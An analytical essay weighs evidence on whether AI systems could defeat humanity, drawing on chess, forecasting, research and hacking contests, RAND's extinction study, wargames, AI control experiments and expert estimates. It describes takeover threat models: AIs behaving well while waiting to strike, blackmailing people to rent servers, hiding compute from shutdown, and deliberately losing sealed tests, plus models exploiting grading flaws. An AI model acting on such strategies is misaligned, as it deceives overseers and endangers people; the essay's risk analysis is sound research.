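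An AI that matches every human skill may still be unable to copy what a person does, because it may not be able to own property, vote, sign contracts or walk into a building. Grace adds that people may refuse to trust it. Greater ability can make this distrust worse, because people have more reason to guard against someone who could deceive them. The inequality holds only if the opponent treats the AI the same way as the person it replaces.

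Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best counterargument and gives two replies. AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. It also may not need a body, because people already do much of what they do for someone they have never met.

### Positions that nobody could win

Hoel bases his whole case on starting positions. In chess, he argues, even a casual player will beat a superintelligence that has only a king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks great human players would consistently beat an opponent that thinks 100 times as fast if it started 30 seconds late, because its units don't move any faster. He also imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation. He compares it to playing StarCraft with a single drone when the enemy's bases already cover the map.

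Hoel is right that some positions can't be won by intelligence, but his StarCraft figure is a guess and his chess example is an easy one. Results from odds chess suggest that people underestimate how large a handicap a specially trained program can overcome.

Others argue more generally that intelligence isn't omnipotence. Even the smartest agent needs energy, has to obey the laws of physics, and must run experiments to learn what it can't deduce. When DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, it mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret winning one. This is a good reason to reject stories in which an AI thinks for a moment and then gains seemingly magical powers. It is a weaker reason to expect people to win, since AlphaZero would have easily beaten any grandmaster with those familiar openings.

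### Choosing when to begin

The stronger reply to Hoel is that an AI wouldn't have to start from a losing position. His games start at a fixed moment, but a capable adversary could wait. Karnofsky expects people to spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving it control of robots and weapons. AIs that wanted to take over would mostly behave well in the meantime. He compares them to rebels who avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to rise together.

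The AIs would also need somewhere to run where humans couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be working normally. One of Hoel's readers thought even this unnecessary, because people may voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI. By the time the AI's goals diverged from ours, we would be by far the weaker side.

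If an AI can wait, its chance of winning depends on its best opportunity rather than its average one. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning in nine years out of ten and a 90% chance in the tenth. If it acts in a year picked at random, its chance is 13.5%. If it can recognize the good year and act only then, its chance is 90%.

It may be hard for an AI to recognize a good year to attack. Barak remarks that many famous surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, would never have happened if the attackers had been better at predicting the outcome. A better forecaster would start fewer conflicts and win a larger share of them. Waiting is also risky, because people can use the time to improve their defenses, and a newer AI with different goals may replace the one that is waiting.

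If people instead keep AI scarce, an AI trying to take over has fewer allies. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous, since a single escaped AI could rent plenty of computing power with little competition. Its early growth might look to an outsider like that of an ordinary trading firm leasing servers. This scenario is closest to Hoel's lone drone, and the AI would have to survive a long period in which discovery could end the attempt.

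In either case, years without an attack would be poor evidence that AI is too weak to win, because an AI that couldn't win might behave the same way as one that was waiting until it could.

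## What evidence could support or undermine the claim about humanity

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Years without an attack are weak evidence by that standard, but other kinds of evidence may be stronger.

The claim is that future AI systems, acting together, would nearly always defeat humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't make humanity lose control.

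### How far a result should move us

If a result has a 0.9 chance of appearing when the claim is true and a 0.6 chance when it is false, seeing it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should now be 60% confident in the claim. Five independent results of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and raise that confidence to 88%.

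If the result fails to appear, we multiply the odds by 0.1 / 0.4, and confidence falls from 50% to 20%. So when we expect a result whether or not the claim is true, not finding it lowers our confidence more than finding it would raise it.

Results that share a cause aren't independent. If AI has beaten people at one skill because all its abilities improved, we should expect it to win at similar skills too, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose each of the other four results has a 0.98 chance if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. All five together raise the confidence to only 63%. This matters because a few companies, using similar methods, built most of the AI systems in the contests that people cite.

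### AI against people, one skill at a time

Forecasting has some of the best records of people and AI competing directly. In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots predict current events. Metaculus' own bots placed 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three cups from summer 2025 to spring 2026, each with more than 500 entrants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second.

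When many bots enter, the best may just be lucky. Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which is a fairer comparison because it matches a team of professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
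| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could actually be about 6 points better. The four best individuals were all human, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

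On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts AI level with people who have outstanding forecasting records. *The copier line* objects that the forecasters could see market prices for some of the questions. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than those prices and none clearly did better. Part of the parity may therefore reflect how hard it is for both people and programs to improve on a price they have already seen.

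Forecasting would help an AI choose when to attack, and these results suggest that it would choose about as well as skilled people. If bots stayed level with the professionals for years while improving at everything else, that would count against the claim and support Barak and Edelman's argument that the future is too unpredictable for a better mind to gain much by planning.

Research is another skill that could decide a conflict, since the side that improves its AI faster could pull ahead. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose good experiments. A model or a human expert proposed experiments on eight AI research problems, and the same separate AI wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

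Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results using 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for inventions, meaning methods with at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature. They found none in 540 of the models' submissions and none in the experts' submissions, but people had an edge in judging evidence. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

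The problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though a drop that size could be due to chance with so few problems. If AI's advantage kept disappearing on research without a clear score, we should doubt that it would carry over to a war.

Hacking is closer to what a hostile AI would have to do. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. Anthropic had given the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. If defenders with such models fixed flaws faster than attackers with equally good models could exploit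 them, better hacking would not help the AI side much.

The evidence on persuasion comes from an older study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details it had no clear advantage. Changing someone's opinion in a short debate is also much easier than persuading them to help an AI against their own interests. If models really tried to do the latter and failed, that would be better evidence against the claim than any of the debate results.

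In physical contests, AI has to cope with noise and delay. In 2022 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. If the two sides were evenly matched, Swift would do at least that well about one time in five. In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat three former champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi. Both drones flew on prepared courses. If a drone kept losing to people in unfamiliar places, that would show that this skill doesn't transfer well.

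Most of these contests are open to Barak and Edelman's objection that the people have no AI to help them. TasteVal's experts, for example, couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A better test would match AI alone against people working with AI. If the mixed teams kept winning as models improved, that would undermine the claim.

### One champion against the world

Chess players have also tested whether a crowd can make up for having weaker members. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. Nobody on the World Team was as strong as Kasparov, and 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

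In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen (2007) explains how the crowd played so well. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser to the team, collected the best ideas from its online forum and from strong players. She organized them into a public tree of possible moves and replies, so people didn't waste time on lines that others had already refuted. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. In an earlier game, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that wasn't organized this way.

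Krush and Kenneth Regan later proved that the World Team could still have drawn after its 50th move. It lost the draw on move 54 by following a mistaken recommendation from Krush. The way the team was organized had made it strong, but also made it depend heavily on one person's judgment. Kasparov also had the advantage of being able to read the team's forum discussions.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, played a game against a crowd that had 24 hours to vote on each move. The pieces on the back row were shuffled at the start, which made memorized openings useless. Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of nearly 70,000 people the year before. Chess.com, which hosted Carlsen's game, predicted in its notice, *Announcing*, that he would "almost definitely" win.

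TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen drew against 143,000 people after 32 moves. If "almost definitely" means a 95% chance of winning, Carlsen would fail to win 1 in 20 such games. If his chance were 60%, he would fail to win 8 in 20. The draw therefore favors the 60% figure by 8 to 1. But the crowd nearly lost early on, when 35% voted for a move that would have given away a piece, and that move fell about 700 votes short.

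These games are evidence that a well-organized crowd can play far better than its average member, so comparing AI with individuals may understate what humanity can do. They are weaker evidence about a very large gap in ability, because the crowds included grandmasters and the 1999 team also used chess programs.

A match between Stockfish and a well-organized crowd without computers would be more relevant. On the middle estimate from the chain that began in Bonn, a crowd at the champion's level would draw about one game in ten and lose the rest. It would draw three or more games out of ten only 7% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that organization can make up for a large gap. Stockfish winning every game would be weaker evidence for the claim about humanity, because a crowd playing chess can make only one move at a time and has no way to use its numbers.

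### Whether AI could kill everyone

A contest shows who is better at something, but the most extreme version of the claim also requires a physical way to kill everyone. In 2025 a team at RAND looked for one, without considering whether AI would want to use it. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and changes to the climate.

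They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction.

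Ordinary global warming wouldn't wipe out humanity either, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tons of them, less than the plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's view that this was a true extinction threat and might disprove their hypothesis, although they couldn't say what AI would contribute to it.

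The team concluded that, in every scenario, the AI could cause extinction only if it had that aim, controlled key physical systems, could get human help and avoid detection, and could keep going without people to maintain it.

Critics objected that a superintelligence might find a method the team hadn't considered, or combine several. The team accepted that combining methods would make extinction more likely. For example, an AI could launch nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

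A more important criticism is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands had about 9 million people when it surrendered to Germany in 1940, soon after a bombing raid on Rotterdam that killed about 1,150, or roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender could decide later what to do with everyone. The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch army had already been fighting for days and most people expected to survive the surrender. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them would have less reason to give up, though the AI could hide its intentions.

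RAND's findings therefore bear much more on whether AI could cause extinction than on whether it could defeat us. The finding that nuclear war would leave survivors hardly changes the odds of defeat, because we would expect survivors whether or not AI could take control by other means. The findings on disease and industrial gases are more informative because the team began as skeptics and still couldn't rule those routes out.

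The best place to look for evidence against the claim is AI's need for human maintenance. Engineers could estimate how long data centers, power plants and chip factories would run without repairs. If the estimate stayed at a few weeks even as robots improved, an AI that killed everyone would soon destroy itself. Its need for maintenance wouldn't protect people from an AI that kept some of them alive to do the repairs.

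### Wargames and scripted opponents

The Sociable calls RAND's study a wargame, but RAND analyzed scenarios without players responding to each other. In a real wargame, each side has to respond to the other's moves. How much a wargame shows depends on how freely the opponent can choose those moves.

The Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, is a well-known example of what can go wrong. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle so that the American side couldn't intercept them, then used missiles and small boats to sink 16 ships in a surprise attack. The organizers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. Its victory shows only that it could beat an opponent under those restrictions.

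Exercises about AI have a similar limitation. In games run by the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, one participant plays the AI. That participant can only use strategies a person would think of, so human victories are weak evidence against the claim. A human defeat is more informative if the AI's moves were realistic, because a more capable opponent could make them too. If officials take three days to agree to shut down a data center in an exercise, a real AI could also use those three days.

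A newer kind of exercise uses a real AI. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs while a team of attackers directed it to hide flaws in some of them. The defenders checked the programs with a weaker model they trusted and limited human help. The attackers knew the defenders' methods and could adapt to them. The best defenses worked considerably better than simple ones.

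Games in which a stronger model attacks and a weaker one helps defend are a small version of the contest between a strong AI and people with weaker AI on their side. If defenders kept winning these games as the gap between the two models grew, that would count against the claim, especially if new attackers had plenty of time to look for weaknesses. The time matters because KataGo's defenses also looked good until somebody trained a new adversary.

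### Incidents

AI systems sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. The number of incidents is not very informative by itself, because it will rise as more people use AI, even if each system becomes safer. Severity matters more. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. The mildest, *deviation*, causes some harm, but too little for US agencies to call it a national-level event. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.

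Most incidents are better evidence about whether an AI might act against people than about whether it would win. To judge whether it would win, we need to know whether anyone was trying to stop it, how far it got, and how long people took to notice. Getting past a carelessly designed safeguard is much weaker evidence that an AI would win than defeating a team of experts who expected it to try.

Suppose people contained all of the first 100 serious AI incidents. By the same reasoning as for an unbeaten chess player, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such incidents would escape containment. But this estimate assumes that later incidents resemble earlier ones. An AI planning to win would probably be more capable than its predecessors and would choose a moment when containment was weak.

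The most reassuring evidence would be that people detected and stopped incidents faster as AI became more capable. A series of incidents that people discovered only by accident would be the most worrying, because they might have missed others.

### What experts expect

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

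Other experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Axios reports estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The odds at 99.99% are about 90,000 times the odds at 10%, so moving someone from the lower figure to the higher one would take about 28 independent results like the one in the opening example.

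These estimates don't directly answer the question of who would win. If a takeover requires a conflict, then

chance of a takeover = chance of a conflict × chance that AI wins it

An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of AI takeover could mean that a conflict is certain and AI has a 10% chance of winning it, or that a conflict has a 10% chance of happening and AI would certainly win. The estimate therefore sets only a lower limit on AI's chance of winning a conflict. It doesn't set even that limit if the expert also counts disasters that people cause with AI, as some do.

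Experts also read each other's work and often rely on the same few arguments. Ten experts who accept Karnofsky's argument about numbers provide little more evidence than one, unless they checked it separately. Agreement among people who began with different views is stronger evidence. If experts who expected AI to win tried seriously to plan its victory and kept concluding that it would fail, that would be good evidence against the claim.

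*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a skeptical essay, cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting research to argue that experts overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts become nearly useless beyond about five years. Christiano's three-year horizon falls within that limit. But people earn good forecasting records on questions that resemble past events, and *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, describes deep uncertainty about events that have never happened.

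Rao (2026) shows in *Revenge of the Experts* how useful past cases can be when they exist. Most pairs of countries almost never fight, so the rate of war across all pairs is a poor guide to whether a crisis will lead to war. But 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war. Of the crises in which leaders believed their country's existence was at stake, 69% led to at least serious clashes, compared with 37% of crises with lower stakes.

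Forecasters have no comparable list of conflicts between people and AI, so they have to choose what to compare such a conflict with. No earlier technology has taken over the world, which suggests a very low risk, but apes lost control of their future to a more intelligent species, which suggests a high one. A forecaster's record on elections and ceasefires doesn't show which comparison is better.

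Time will provide some evidence, but slowly. Suppose one expert gives a takeover within three years a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If three years pass without one, the odds shift by only 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2 to 1, in favor of the second expert. Even this shift only concerns whether a takeover would happen, since AI might still have won a conflict that never began.

### A contest that can happen only once

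Even an AI victory in an actual conflict with humanity would be only weak evidence of dominance. Suppose we think it equally likely that AI would win 99% of such conflicts or 60% of them. An AI victory would raise our confidence in the 99% figure from 50% to only 62%. A human victory would lower it to about 2%, because humans would have a 1% chance of winning if that figure were right and a 40% chance if the other were. More contests would give stronger evidence, as more games do in chess, but people could not repeat this contest after losing it.

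Both sides would also change before anyone could repeat the contest. If AI research efficiency keeps doubling every three months, as it has on TasteVal, a measurement of it will be 16 times too low after a year. Meanwhile, people may build better defenses or put AI in charge of more weapons and factories. A human victory in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about 2030, and anyone who makes the claim should say which year's AI and which defenses it covers.

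A decisive test of whether an AI could take over would be dangerous, because we would have to give it a real chance to do so, with access to money, computers and people it could persuade. A sealed test is much safer, but it leaves out many of the opportunities that Karnofsky thinks would make AI dangerous.

An AI might also lose a sealed test on purpose. Suppose an AI that could win would pretend to be weak half the time, while one that couldn't win would always lose. If we start at even odds and the AI loses, our confidence that it could win should fall only to 33%. If a capable AI would always pretend, the loss shouldn't change our confidence at all. A win would be much more convincing, because an AI can't win by pretending to be stronger than it is. Sealed tests are therefore better at showing that AI has a dangerous ability than at showing that it doesn't.
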